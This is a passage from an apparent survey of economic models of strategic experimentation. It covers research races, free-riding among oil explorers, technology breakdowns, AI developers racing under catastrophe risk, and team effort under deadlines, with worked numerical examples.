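Without a lag, Klein and colleagues find the result derived above, with full investment up to the cutoff, as a funding agency that received the prize would choose. With a lag, total investment is still what the agency would choose, about 0.73 units per project of uncertain feasibility when the prior is 0.4, but too much of it comes early, with 0.48 units in the first wave. The agency would hold some money back until it had seen the first results, whereas an investor with only one chance gains nothing from waiting.

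Complete breaks in investment depend on the cost being linear. If the cost per unit rises with the amount each investor puts in, investment never stops, though it can still rise and fall when the lag is neither very short nor very long. If investors don't know the exact lag, only a limited number of breaks occur. If they can choose when to invest, they may invest in batches one lag apart, and competition removes all their expected profit.

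Klein and colleagues point to evidence that company R&D is uneven, including American data from 1968 to 2020 in which periods of inaction precede sharp increases. The fixed costs of starting a project could produce the same pattern. A sharper test would check whether the pauses last longer in fields where results take longer to arrive, which the model predicts and fixed costs alone would not.

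## When everyone learns from and gains by the first success

In the races described so far, a rival's success takes the prize away, but a success can also help a rival. Suppose two oil companies each earn a steady income from an old field and can move some of their rigs to an unexplored region. If one of them strikes oil there, the other learns that the region is rich and can drill there too. Keller and colleagues use oil exploration as an example of strategic experimentation, in which players learn from each other's trials as well as their own.

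Each company has one unit of effort a year and puts a share a of it into the new region. Effort at the old field earns s a year per unit. If the new region is good, a company makes finds there at rate λa, and a full unit of effort there earns g a year on average, which is more than s. If the region is bad, effort there earns nothing. The companies see each other's drilling and finds, so they always hold the same belief q that the region is good. Until someone finds oil, q falls with the companies' total effort in the new region, by the formula from the previous section. The first find raises q to 1, and both companies then drill only in the new region.

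The examples below use s = 1, g = 2, λ = 0.2 and r = 0.1. With these values, a company that works full-time in a good region makes a find worth 10 about every five years.

### What a trial is worth

At a belief q, a company that drills full-time in the new region gives up s − qg a year in expected income. A short-sighted company would accept no such loss and would leave once q fell below s/g, which is 0.5 in the example. A far-sighted company stays longer because of what a find would reveal. Its finds arrive at rate λq, and the first one raises its income from s to g for good, a gain worth (g − s)/r. When the company is about to give up anyway, a failed trial costs it nothing beyond the lost income. It therefore stops at the belief where the cost equals the expected gain:

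s − qg = λq(g − s)/r

In the example, this belief is 0.25. Drilling then costs 0.5 a year and offers a 5% yearly chance of a gain worth 10.

If N companies act together, a trial costs the same but all N of them gain from a find, so the right-hand side is N times as large. Solving for q gives the cooperative cutoff:

q = (r/λ)s / ((r/λ + N)(g − s) + (r/λ)s)

Two cooperating companies stop at a cutoff of 1/6, and five stop at 1/12. The interest rate affects the cutoff here, unlike in the winner-takes-all race, because much of the reward is the income that follows the first find.

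Cooperating companies work at full effort until they reach their cutoff. With a prior of 0.5, two of them put in 8.0 units of effort before giving up, while a company that counts only its own gain stops after 5.5 units. Even if the region is good, the longer search fails with probability 1/5 and the shorter one with probability 1/3.

### Free-riding

Bolton and Harris treat information from trials as a public good, because every company can use it but only the company that drills pays for it. This leads to free-riding, in which companies work less because others' effort brings them the information anyway. Keller and colleagues prove that free-riding makes every Markov perfect equilibrium of their game inefficient. When two companies are close to the cooperative cutoff of 1/6, the one paying for another trial can expect to gain only about half of what it spends, so it would rather stop.

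Their game has exactly one symmetric equilibrium. In the example, both companies work at full effort while q is above 0.434. Below that, each would rather rest and watch if the other went on drilling at full effort. They can't both rest either, since a company with nobody to watch would drill until q reached 0.25. Each therefore drills just enough to leave the other indifferent between drilling and resting:

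a = (rV − s)/((N − 1)(s − qg))

Here rV is the value of a company's place in the game, expressed as a steady yearly income. An indifferent company values a unit of effort in the new region at exactly its cost, s − qg. The other companies supply (N − 1)a of these units, and rV exceeds s only because of the free information they produce. As q approaches 0.25, rV falls to s and effort falls to zero. Each company's effort is 0.46 at a belief of 0.4, 0.15 at 0.35 and 0.03 at 0.3.

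At a belief of 0.35, the two companies together explore less than a third as much as one company would alone. If neither finds anything, the belief takes about 12 years to fall from 0.5 to 0.3, compared with 4.2 years for a lone company. It never quite reaches 0.25, although the companies' total effort approaches the 5.5 units a lone company would put in. Each is still better off than it would be alone, because it earns most of its old income while it waits and shares the cost of the early trials.

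The problem gets worse with more companies. Five companies begin to hold back at a belief of 0.476 instead of 0.434, and their effort still falls to zero at 0.25. They abandon a good region with probability 1/3, compared with 1/11 if they cooperated.

### Taking turns

Exploration need not slow down so much if the companies drill one at a time. The last company to drill can expect no more free information, so it faces the same choice as a lone company and stops at 0.25. Keller and colleagues conclude that total effort is the same in every equilibrium in which each company uses only one site at a time and switches a finite number of times. These equilibria differ only in how quickly the companies make that effort and who pays for it.

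The simplest arrangement might seem to be one in which company B drills at all beliefs above 0.25 and company A drills only above some higher cutoff. But no equilibrium has all players using simple cutoffs. Drilling is a best reply only if

rV > s + (effort of the others) × (s − qg)

Company A rests at the end while B pays for the information, so A's position is worth more. As a result, at some beliefs A would drill whatever B did, while B would rather rest if A was drilling. At those beliefs the companies have to swap roles, with A drilling while B rests. In the example, both drill until the belief falls to 0.436, then only A drills until 0.409, and then only B drills until 0.25.

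| Starting from q = 0.5 | Value of a place, as yearly income | Years without a find until q = 0.3 | Chance of abandoning a good region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company alone | 1.192 | 4.2 | 1/3 |
| Two, symmetric equilibrium | 1.218 | 12 | 1/3 |
| Two, swapping roles once | A: 1.273, B: 1.212 | 3.6 | 1/3 |
| Two, cooperating | 1.267 | 2.1 | 1/5 |

Swapping roles raises the average value from 1.218 to 1.242. Company A does slightly better than under cooperation, while B does slightly worse than in the symmetric equilibrium. If the companies swap more often at low beliefs, they share the cost more evenly and both keep drilling longer, which raises their joint payoff further.

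With infinitely many swaps, the companies can keep drilling until the belief is close to 1/6. Each company's turns become ever shorter, and since nobody has a last turn, the argument for stopping at 0.25 no longer applies. A company that skips its turn leaves the belief too high for the other to begin its own. Exploration is still too slow, because only one company drills at a time. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019) note in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* that these equilibria have no counterpart if players can change their actions only at fixed intervals, however short.

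When companies differ in skill, it is easier to settle which one keeps experimenting the longest. Das, Klein and Schmid (2019), in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, find that an equilibrium in which both players use simple cutoffs exists if and only if their technologies differ enough. When it exists, it is better for the two players together than any other equilibrium. If one company in the example found oil at a rate of 0.15 instead of 0.2, it would stop at a belief of 0.44 when working alone, while its rival would continue until 0.25. The total amount of experimentation is again the same in every Markov perfect equilibrium, so a difference in skill can speed up the search but cannot prolong it.

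### Breakthroughs that do not settle the question

A single find may not prove that a region is rich, because a poor one can contain a few small pockets of oil. Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, study successes that also occur when the option is bad, only less often. Write λ for the arrival rate of finds in a good region and λ′ for the lower rate in a poor one. A find then changes the belief from q to

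λq/(λq + λ′(1 − q))

Each find multiplies the odds that the region is good by λ/λ′. With λ = 1 and λ′ = 0.25, the odds quadruple, so one find raises a belief of 0.2 to 0.5, and a second straight afterwards raises it to 0.8. Between finds, the odds fall at a proportional rate of (λ − λ′)A, so about 1.8 units of effort without a find cancel the effect of one find.

This example keeps s = 1, g = 2 and r/λ = 0.5 from the earlier one, so r is now 0.5. A poor region earns 0.5 a year instead of nothing. A short-sighted company leaves when its belief falls to 1/3, a lone far-sighted one at 0.192, and two cooperating ones at 1/7.

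Effort can now recover after falling, rather than only falling until a single decisive event. When the belief has fallen to 0.2, two companies in the symmetric equilibrium have almost stopped exploring. If one of them then makes a find, the belief jumps to 0.5, where drilling is profitable even for a short-sighted company, and both return to full effort. Without further finds, their effort fades again. Effort can recover only while at least one company is still drilling, because new evidence comes only from drilling.

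This prospect of a revival gives a company a reason to work that it did not have when one find settled whether the region was good. Bolton and Harris named this the encouragement effect. A company works more because its own success would lead others to work, which benefits the company. Keller and Rady list two conditions for the effect. A company's drilling now must make others more likely to drill later, and their later drilling must be useful to that company. After a conclusive find, the company already knows that the region is good, so others' finds can teach it nothing. After an inconclusive find that raises the belief to 0.5, it still wants to learn more, and a rival that resumes drilling shares the cost of learning.

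Bolton and Harris established the effect for the symmetric equilibrium of a model in which income fluctuates continuously and each fluctuation is weak evidence. Keller and Rady prove that it occurs in every Markov perfect equilibrium of their model, meaning that at least one player continues at beliefs where a lone player would have given up.

The proof is by contradiction. If every company stopped at the lone company's cutoff, a find at that point would have to be worth exactly as much to each of them as to a lone company. But it would be worth more, because after the find the other companies would also be drilling and producing free information. Each company would therefore have a reason to drill a little longer.

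The effect also makes it easier for companies to take turns. In the game with conclusive finds, the last company to drill bears the final costs alone and stops where a lone company would. It must therefore do worse near the cutoff than in the symmetric equilibrium, unless the companies swap roles infinitely often. When finds are inconclusive, a finite number of swaps can make every company, including the last to drill, better off than in the symmetric equilibrium.

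In some of Keller and Rady's examples, a company drilling alone values its position more as the belief falls, because its turn to rest is getting closer. Promising the last company a larger share of the benefits after a find keeps it drilling at lower beliefs. But it also makes the payoffs more unequal, so joint drilling ends at a higher belief. Keller and Rady therefore suspect that no single equilibrium is best at every belief.

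### Threatening to stop

All these equilibria assume that effort depends only on the current belief, so a company that rests when it should drill suffers no retaliation. Hörner and colleagues drop this assumption. Suppose each company drills until the other fails to do its share, and then stops too. If this threat is credible, a company that rests ends all exploration. Each company then has to choose between exploration by everyone and exploration by no one, which is the choice the companies would face if they decided together.

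The threat to stop drilling is credible when the belief is below the lone company's cutoff, because a company whose rivals have stopped would not gain by drilling. But a find may arrive while a company is shirking. If it raises the belief enough, every company will want to drill regardless of what happened before, and the shirker will escape punishment. When news comes only from finds, threats therefore produce full efficiency only if a find at the cooperative cutoff leaves the belief no higher than the lone company's cutoff. In the example with inconclusive finds, a find at the cooperative cutoff of 1/7 raises the belief to 0.4, above the lone company's cutoff of 0.192, so two companies cannot reach the efficient outcome.

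After a conclusive find everybody drills for ever, so no punishment is possible. Threats therefore cannot extend the search below a belief of 0.25 in the first example, and the companies still abandon a good region with probability 1/3. But threats can keep effort from fading, and in the best equilibrium both companies work at full effort almost until the belief reaches 0.25. A place in the game is then worth about 1.253 a year, compared with 1.218 in the symmetric equilibrium and 1.267 under cooperation. Most of the loss from free-riding in this example came from slow exploration, and quick retaliation can remove that part.

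Hörner and colleagues compute an example with five players, inconclusive successes at rates of 1 and 0.2, and a discount rate of 1:

| | Belief at which effort stops |
| --- | --- |
| One player alone | 0.455 |
| Five, symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium | 0.450 |
| Five, best equilibrium with threats | 0.399 |
| Five, cooperating | 0.270 |

The encouragement effect lowers the cutoff by only 0.005 here, while threats cover almost a third of the distance to the cooperative cutoff.

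If income also carries a continuous, noisy signal of quality, as in Bolton and Harris's model, threats of punishment can bring the players arbitrarily close to full efficiency, provided they can react quickly enough. Such a signal changes the belief only slightly at a time, so the belief stays low enough after good news for the punishment to remain credible. Good news is also frequent, so a player who shirks immediately gives up something valuable.

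The proof compares what a player saves by shirking for one interval with what the player loses by ending cooperation, when players can revise their effort only once every Δ units of time. The saving shrinks in proportion to Δ, but the loss shrinks no faster than Δ to the power 3/4. Cutting the interval by a factor of 10,000 reduces the saving 10,000-fold and the loss at most 1,000-fold. For short enough intervals, the loss exceeds the saving, even if the signal is faint.

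Companies that learn from one another can avoid free-riding, but these results do not show that they will. The same kind of threat can also support an equilibrium in which companies get little more than they would alone, so the theory allows a wide range of outcomes. The theory also requires each company to notice quickly when another reduces its effort.

### When only the finder sees the result

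Companies can often see where a rival is drilling but not what it has found. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, study this situation with two players who take turns choosing between a safe and a risky option. A single success proves that the risky option is good, but only the player who has the success sees it.

A player who has succeeded never goes back to the safe option, so when a player stops, the rival can infer that all of that player's trials have failed. A player who continues may have succeeded or may still be looking. This gives a player a reason to go on after a string of failures, because a rival who suspects a success may make another trial too. The player can later learn the result of that trial from whether the rival carries on, so it gets information from two trials while making only one itself.

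Suppose a trial costs 1 and, if the option is good, has a 0.2 probability of a success that pays 10. Next year's payoffs count for 90% as much as this year's. If results are public, a player stops when their probability that the option is good falls to 0.263. If results are private and another trial would persuade the rival to make one too, Renault and colleagues' formula for the encouragement cutoff gives 0.196.

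They prove that in every Nash equilibrium, players make at least as many trials when results are private as when they are public. In equilibria without randomization, they show that the number of trials on a bad option is between the social optimum minus two and twice the optimum. They require a player who sees its rival stop to conclude that the rival has had no success.

In the example, with a prior of 0.5, the two players make five trials of a bad option when results are public, though seven would be best for them together. When results are private, they make between seven and fourteen in any equilibrium without randomization. If the option is good, the chance that every trial fails is 33% with five trials, 21% with seven and 4% with fourteen. Trials beyond seven make the players more likely to discover a good option, but the two lose more overall from running those trials than they gain.

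Two incentives limit this bluffing. A player who keeps working delays the moment when its rival's choice to stop or continue reveals what the rival has found. And the longer the rival has been working, the more a player gains by waiting for that news. These incentives can conflict so strongly that no equilibrium without randomization exists, and then the upper bound of twice the optimum does not apply.

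Renault and colleagues let players act only at separate dates because players who could switch at any instant could send messages at no loss by stopping for a moment and starting again. In 2015 Paul Heidhues, Sven Rady and Philipp Strack studied a similar game in which players can talk, and found that players who start out optimistic enough can reach the socially best amount of experimentation. Successes can become known because a player who is sure that the option is good has no reason to lie about it.

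### Sharing the reward between winner and losers

Instead of relying on threats or secrecy, players can agree beforehand on how to divide the gains from a breakthrough. Wu (2024), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, adds this possibility to the game of Keller and colleagues. Recall that L is what remains to a player after someone else has won. Wu shows that the efficient outcome is a Markov perfect equilibrium if and only if

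L = s/r

The right-hand side is what the player would earn by staying with the safe option forever. When the condition holds, one player's success neither helps nor harms the others, and the winner receives the whole joint gain. Each player therefore weighs the cost of a trial against the same benefit that a planner would. The efficient outcome is also the only Markov perfect equilibrium, whereas many equilibria exist when players can use threats.

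In the oil example, a find by one company raises the other's income from 1 to 2 a year, which raises the value of the other's position from 10 to 20. To restore efficiency, the other company would have to pay the finder 10. This payment would raise the finder's total gain from discovering that the region is good from 10 to 20, and a company would then stop drilling at 1/6 instead of 0.25.

Wu describes a small-scale version for people fishing in a lake that may contain no fish. They all put money into a pot. The first to catch a fish wins it, and everyone gets their stake back if nobody catches anything.

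The race in the previous section, where firms stopped research at the point that maximized their joint profit, already meets this condition. A loser in that race stops paying for research and is as well off as if it had never taken part. The condition fails when a discovery makes the loser's existing business less profitable, as in Wu's example of a new drug that takes sales from older ones. Each firm then works partly to avoid losing, and research continues for too long.

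A regulator could correct this by making the winner compensate each loser for its lost profit. If a loser's yearly profit fell from 1 to 0.6 and the interest rate was 10%, the payment would be 4. The regulator would need to know who made the discovery and how much the losers' profits fell, but not how much each firm had spent or when the research began. Wu proves that the same payment works when firms cannot see each other's effort.

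The condition does not depend on the size of the winner's reward, the number of players or the arrival rate of breakthroughs. A larger prize makes the players search longer, but it also raises the amount of search that is best for them jointly. Under winner-takes-all, the losers would get nothing, not even their safe income, and players would work too much. An equal split also fails, because a player who has done no work would gain as much from a breakthrough as the one who made it.

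Equal shares may still seem fairer, for instance to mathematicians who are trying to prove a theorem together and don't want to argue about who had the decisive idea. Wu proposes dividing part of the reward according to each person's share of total effort at the moment of the breakthrough, a/A, and the rest equally. Since a/A is also the chance that a given person made the breakthrough, the incentive is the same as if the winner received that part. In equilibrium everybody works equally hard, so everybody receives the same amount. They cannot just promise each other equal shares at the start, because a person who worked less would still receive the same share.

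Such contracts rely on an accurate estimate of what the losers would have earned without the discovery. Players work too little if the losers receive more than that, and too much if they receive less. The contracts also work less well when some players are better at research than others, because the efficient plan then has them stop at different beliefs, and a bonus that suits the most productive player gives the others the wrong incentive. Differences in how much effort players have available cause no such problem, as long as each loser's guaranteed payoff is proportional to that player's available effort.

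## When the first event is a failure

In the games so far, the first random event was a success, so players grew more discouraged with each year that passed without one. With a new technology, the event players watch for is often a failure. Boeing equipped its 787 Dreamliner with lithium-ion batteries, which are lighter than the usual nickel-cadmium ones. After the batteries were suspected of causing fires in several incidents, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium for its A350. In *Breakdowns*, Keller and Rady (2015) use this case to introduce a game in which players become more confident the longer they go without a failure.

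Suppose two aircraft makers each put a share a of their production into planes with the new battery. The old battery costs s a year. The new one costs nothing if it is sound. If it is flawed, it breaks down at rate λa and each breakdown costs h, which makes it dearer than the old one on average. Both companies see every breakdown, and a single one proves that the battery is flawed. Let q be the belief that it is sound. While nothing breaks down,

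dq = +λA q(1 − q) dt

The odds that the battery is sound grow by a factor of e^(λZ) after Z units of trouble-free use. This is the formula for a project that may be impossible, with the sign of the exponent reversed.

With s = 1, h = 10, λ = 0.2 and r = 0.1, the new battery saves 1 a year compared with the old one if it is sound and loses 1 a year if it is flawed, the same stakes as in the oil example. About 5.5 units of trouble-free use raise q from 0.5 to 0.75.

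### When companies start

Quiet time only improves the outlook, so a company that finds it worthwhile to start will continue until the first breakdown. A company on its own compares this plan with keeping the old battery for ever. Spread evenly over time, the plan costs (1 − q)λ(rh + s)/(r + λ) a year, which is less than s when q is above 0.25. If N companies act together, they start when q is above

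r(λh − s)/(λ(rh + Ns))

or 1/6 for two companies. These are the cutoffs of the oil example, but they lead to different mistakes. Oil companies that begin exploring may give up on a good region after a run of bad luck. Aircraft makers that begin using a sound battery never give it up, but if they start out too pessimistic, they never try it.

When the companies act separately, each would like the other to take the early risks. Keller and Rady show that there is a single symmetric equilibrium, in which effort is zero at low beliefs, rises with q, and reaches its maximum while q is still below 0.5, the belief at which the new battery has the same expected running cost as the old one. In the middle range, each company is indifferent between the two batteries, and its effort is

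a = rV/((N − 1)((1 − q)λh − s))

Here V is the amount a company expects to save from its position in the game, compared with using the old battery forever. The last bracket is the extra yearly cost it expects from the new battery, given the current belief.

| Belief that the new option is good | Effort of each when a success settles the question | Effort of each when a failure settles it |
| --- | --- | --- |
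| 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The oil companies move down this table as time passes, while the aircraft makers move up it until a breakdown occurs. Starting from a belief of 0.25, the aircraft makers need about four years without a breakdown to reach full effort. Two cooperating companies would work at full effort from the start and would need a year and a half without a breakdown to reach the belief that the aircraft makers hold after those four years.

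The aircraft makers start trials at a belief of 0.207, which is too low for a company on its own to start. This is the encouragement effect. A quiet month is good news but does not settle the question, so the other company runs more trials, and those trials are still informative. The oil game lacks this effect when one find is conclusive.

Free information can still do harm. Suppose that at a belief of 0.25 both companies could see a test result that would move the belief to 0.22 or 0.28 with equal probability. The value of each company's place would fall by about 2% on average. A company can use the result to choose its own effort better, but the other company also changes its effort, and Keller and Rady explain that the harm from the other company's change can outweigh the benefit.

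If the companies take turns instead, they start at 0.178, closer to the cooperative cutoff. In the most unequal arrangement, the company that goes first, when the risk is greatest, does better than the one that rests. The resting company gains nothing from the other's trial, since good results only bring forward its own turn to pay for trials. In the oil game, the company that ran the final, least promising trials did worse.

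If a sound battery also sometimes fails, a breakdown lowers q without proving the battery unsound, and optimistic companies continue. Keller and Rady find that the symmetric equilibrium keeps the same shape.

### A disaster that ends everybody's profits

A breakdown costs money, but the companies can go back to the old battery. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a failure that leaves no such fallback. Competition among AI developers motivates the paper. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

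In the model, two firms advance their technology at the same constant speed, and each can stop at any time but can't restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology z and falls with its rival's. While at least one firm is still advancing, a disaster can strike at a rate λ(z) that depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. A disaster permanently reduces both firms' profits to zero. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning profits based on the technology they have reached.

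Both firms know the function λ(z), so they learn nothing about it by surviving another year. Time matters because z grows and the hazard usually grows with it.

Consider a firm whose rival has already stopped. If it stops too, it has a safe yearly profit π for ever, worth π/r. If it continues for a short time dt, it loses all of this with probability λ(z)dt, and otherwise its profit is higher by a proportion G dt, where G is the growth rate that its own progress gives its profit. It should stop when

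G ≤ λ(z)

The discount rate cancels because the firm is weighing a proportional gain in a permanent income against the risk of losing that income.

The growth rate G depends on the rival's position, which gives a lower and an upper limit on how far the technology advances in any equilibrium. The lower limit is the point where a monopolist, meaning a firm whose rival never advanced, would stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never reduces G, so the last firm still running has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist. The upper limit is the point where a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and always wrongly believed that the rival was about to stop. Such a firm expects to pull ahead, so it overestimates the gain from continuing.

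One of their examples lets the firms compete for shares of a growing market. With a growth rate of 0.3 for the market prize, a moderate reward for being ahead, and a hazard that starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 0.4, the formulas give these results:

| Stopping point | Years of development | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best common date for the two firms | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower limit: a monopolist | 1.9 | 44% |
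| Upper limit: a firm that treats its rival as frozen | 3.5 | 78% |

Even the lower limit is later than the date the firms would agree on because, as in the basic race, each firm counts the market share it takes from its rival as a gain. A stronger reward for being ahead raises the upper limit, and a higher hazard lowers both limits. If being ahead brings no extra market share, the two limits are the same.

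### Why one stop leads to another

At the upper limit, a firm stops as soon as its rival does, because it no longer gains enough from going on. Each firm can foresee this, so it knows that stopping there secures a safe income with neither firm ahead. If it continued, it would do worse than against a frozen rival, and continuing would not be worthwhile even then, so neither firm goes past the limit.

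If one firm stops before the upper limit, the other still gains more from progress than it risks, so it carries on for a while. The firms cannot both plan to stop at the same earlier date, because each would gain by staying in slightly longer. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms either stop together at the upper limit or stop at different dates, both before it.

The argument holds only if each firm sees immediately when the other stops and is sure that the other is rational. The danger must also end when development does. If the hazard instead stays at its highest level after both firms stop, stopping only avoids further increases in risk, so a severe but constant hazard would not stop the race.

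### When a stop is hard to see or may not be returned

Suppose now that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. In a second example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α = 0.5 a year, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β = 0.25, the hazard is 1 a year and r = 0.1. With immediate observation, both firms would stop at once. With an average delay of one month, the possible outcomes have these values, in years of current profit:

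| Outcome for a firm | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Both stop now | 10 |
| The rival has stopped, and the firm stops on learning this | 9.6 |
| The firm stops first, and the rival stops on learning this | 9.1 |
| Both race for ever | 1.2 |

Each firm would rather stop second, so each may wait for the other to stop first. But every month that both keep racing costs each firm about 0.6 years of profit, more than it gains by stopping second, so a long wait isn't worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under conditions on how profits and risk develop, the expected overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay when delays are short.

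Long delays are more dangerous. If the average delay exceeds (λ − α + β)/(rα), which is 15 years here, it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster strikes, though there are also equilibria in which both stop. A firm that stopped alone would lose ground for so long that it would do at least as well by continuing.

Doubt about the rival does more damage. Suppose each firm is either rational or of a type that never stops. In the same example, with an average delay of two years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster if the probability that a rival is rational is below 9%. Between 9% and 17%, two rational firms may stop immediately or never stop. Above 17%, the chance that they race forever has an upper bound, which is about 4% when the probability that a rival is rational is 50%.

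These thresholds are low because the race in the example is so deadly that a firm loses little by stopping in vain. A lower hazard would raise them. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, the firms would race to disaster in every equilibrium unless they put the probability of a rational rival above about 38%.

Faster detection can also make things worse. It encourages a firm to stop first, because a rational rival will soon follow. But a firm also loses less by continuing until it confirms that its rival has stopped, which undermines a plan to stop together. If the rival has about an 8% chance of being rational, such a plan works only when the average detection delay is longer than 2.3 years, and stopping first is worthwhile only when the delay is shorter than about seven months. Between those delays, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

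### Slowing down instead of stopping

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms change speed at any time and adds a safety threshold that advances at a fixed speed x, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. The risk is zero while neither firm's technology is beyond the threshold. Firms can therefore keep pace with safety research and still make progress.

Even when firms see each other's speed immediately and know that both are rational, pacing and racing can now both be equilibria. Which ones exist depends on the effective hazard, the constant risk that would make racing from the safety threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, rising risk. Firms can't sustain pacing below (1 − x)(α − β), and racing at every state is no longer a Markov perfect equilibrium above (1 − x)α. Between these values, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to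 do. Firms can sustain pacing there because they can speed up again, so a firm that breaks away can expect its rival to race too. If new capabilities stay hidden for a while before release, a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts, and pacing may then survive at intermediate risk only if the delay is short enough.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each laboratory chooses one constant share of its computing power for research, so it can't stop in response to another laboratory stopping. Each adds to the total risk and, with N equal laboratories, bears only 1/N of the risk it adds. In an illustrative calculation, three laboratories race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance. The 18 months and the 75% come from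 a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of the competition so that the model reproduces the racing speed. The calculation therefore can't show how fast real laboratories would race, and the size of the gap depends on the scenario.

In this model, a laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Adding laboratories also makes each one race harder if the total risk at a given research share stays the same. Gan finds that the laboratories would slow to the jointly best pace if they all published their findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would bear the full risk of its own research. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave some findings out, which would restore part of the incentive to race.

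## Hidden effort, deadlines and the time left after a breakthrough

The firms in the previous section could mostly watch one another, but co-authors in different cities often can't. Each sees a finished proof when it appears in their shared folder, but not how many hours the others spent looking for it. *Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) studies a team of this kind, working on a project that may be impossible. If any partner succeeds, the work ends and every partner receives the same payoff W, but each bears the burden of their own effort.

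Let n be the number of partners, c the cost of a unit of effort, and q the belief that the project is feasible. Suppose a partner considers postponing a small amount of work for a short time dt. Per unit, the work has an expected net gain of λqW − c, so the delay costs r(λqW − c)dt in lost interest. But with probability λq(n − 1)a dt another partner succeeds in the meantime. The postponed work is then unnecessary, which saves c, and the prize arrives anyway. If the saving were larger than the lost interest, everybody would wait, and if it were smaller, everybody would work as hard as possible. In between, the two are equal:

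a = r(λqW − c)/((n − 1)λqc)

Effort therefore falls as the partners become more pessimistic, but, as Bonatti and Hörner put it, collaboration dwindles but does not cease. Effort would reach zero only at the belief c/(λW), the cutoff from the winner-takes-all race. The belief never reaches that cutoff because, as effort falls, each further year brings less evidence against the project and the belief falls ever more slowly.

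This example uses the numbers from that race (λ = 0.2, W = 20, c = 1, r = 0.1 and a prior of 0.5) and limits each partner to one unit of effort a year.

| Years without success | Effort of each of 2 | Total effort of 2 | Effort of each of 5 | Total effort of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 1.57 | 0.22 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
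| 5 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

Five partners start out doing less in total than two. At any given belief about whether the project is feasible, a team of n partners exerts total effort proportional to n/(n − 1), which falls from 2 towards 1 as the team grows. Effort falls because a partner with more colleagues is more likely to find that somebody else has already done the job. The larger team does more in the fifth year only because it has learned less by then. If the project eventually succeeds, the average wait is 1.7 years with two partners and 2.7 with five. The chance of eventual success is the same for both teams, since effort added up over time approaches 5.5 units for any team size. A feasible project therefore fails with probability one third, while two partners who maximized their joint payoff would fail with probability one seventh.

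### The secret slacker

Suppose one of the two partners secretly does nothing for the first year. The other partner, who believes that both have been working, now puts the chance of feasibility at 41%. The slacker knows that only one of them has worked and puts it at 46%. A unit of effort therefore looks more valuable to the slacker than to the diligent partner, which gives the slacker a reason to start working. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, describe the deviation as self-correcting.

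If effort were visible, slacking would pay better. Both partners would then hold the higher belief, and the diligent one would respond by working more in the following years. A partner could in effect pass work on to a colleague by being seen to rest. This is free-riding of the kind that slowed the oil companies, and it makes effort collapse:

| Belief that the project is feasible | Effort of each of 2, hidden | Effort of each of 2, visible |
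| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

In the example, a place in the team is worth 3.88 at the start if effort is hidden and 2.25 if it is visible. The value for visible effort assumes that the partners respond only to the current belief. They might do better with visible effort if they could threaten to stop working after a colleague slacked.

The argument reverses when partners are watching for a failure. Hörner and Skrzypacz explain that if one partner visibly slacks, everybody is less confident than if that partner had worked, because fewer trials have gone by without trouble. The others respond by working less, which punishes the slacker even though nobody planned it.

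### What a deadline changes

In a project without an end date, a partner who postpones work loses only some interest. If success earns nothing after a certain date, the partner can't make up the lost work later. In the two-partner example, both work at full effort from the start if the deadline is at most 2.5 years away. With a longer deadline, each would again hold back at first and wait for the other.

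The best deadline here is 2.5 years, and it raises the value of a place only from 3.88 to 3.89. The partners finish sooner if they succeed, but they give up a feasible project with probability 37% instead of 33%. At the deadline they still believe the project has a 27% chance of being feasible, above the 25% at which even a partner who counted only their own reward would stop. Both would therefore like to extend the deadline then, and if they expect to do so, the deadline loses its effect from the first day.

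When the cost of effort rises with intensity, a deadline also produces a rush. Külpmann (2025), in *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines*, gives each partner a quadratic cost and finds that effort always climbs just before the end. For two patient partners with W = 1, λ = 1, a cost of a²/2 and a project that everybody knows to be feasible, his equation becomes

a = 1/(1 + 1.5s)

where s is the time left. Effort is 0.25 with two years left, 0.40 with one year left and 1 at the last moment. Two rivals in Reinganum's race, with the same cost and prize, made efforts of 0.70, 0.76 and 1 at those dates. Rivals and partners face the same decision in the last instant, when nobody can still gain by waiting, and the difference between them grows with the time left.

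In Külpmann's model, effort rises before the deadline even on the path that is best for the team as a whole, so a late rush does not by itself show that a team has wasted time. If the project may be impossible, effort can fall for a while as the partners lose hope, then rise again as the deadline approaches.

### Changing the reward instead

In Weinschenk's (2016) *Procrastination in teams and contract design*, players also put off work to exploit what others will do later. But deadlines bring no benefit if the players can adjust their effort frequently and write the best possible contract, which may treat them unequally.

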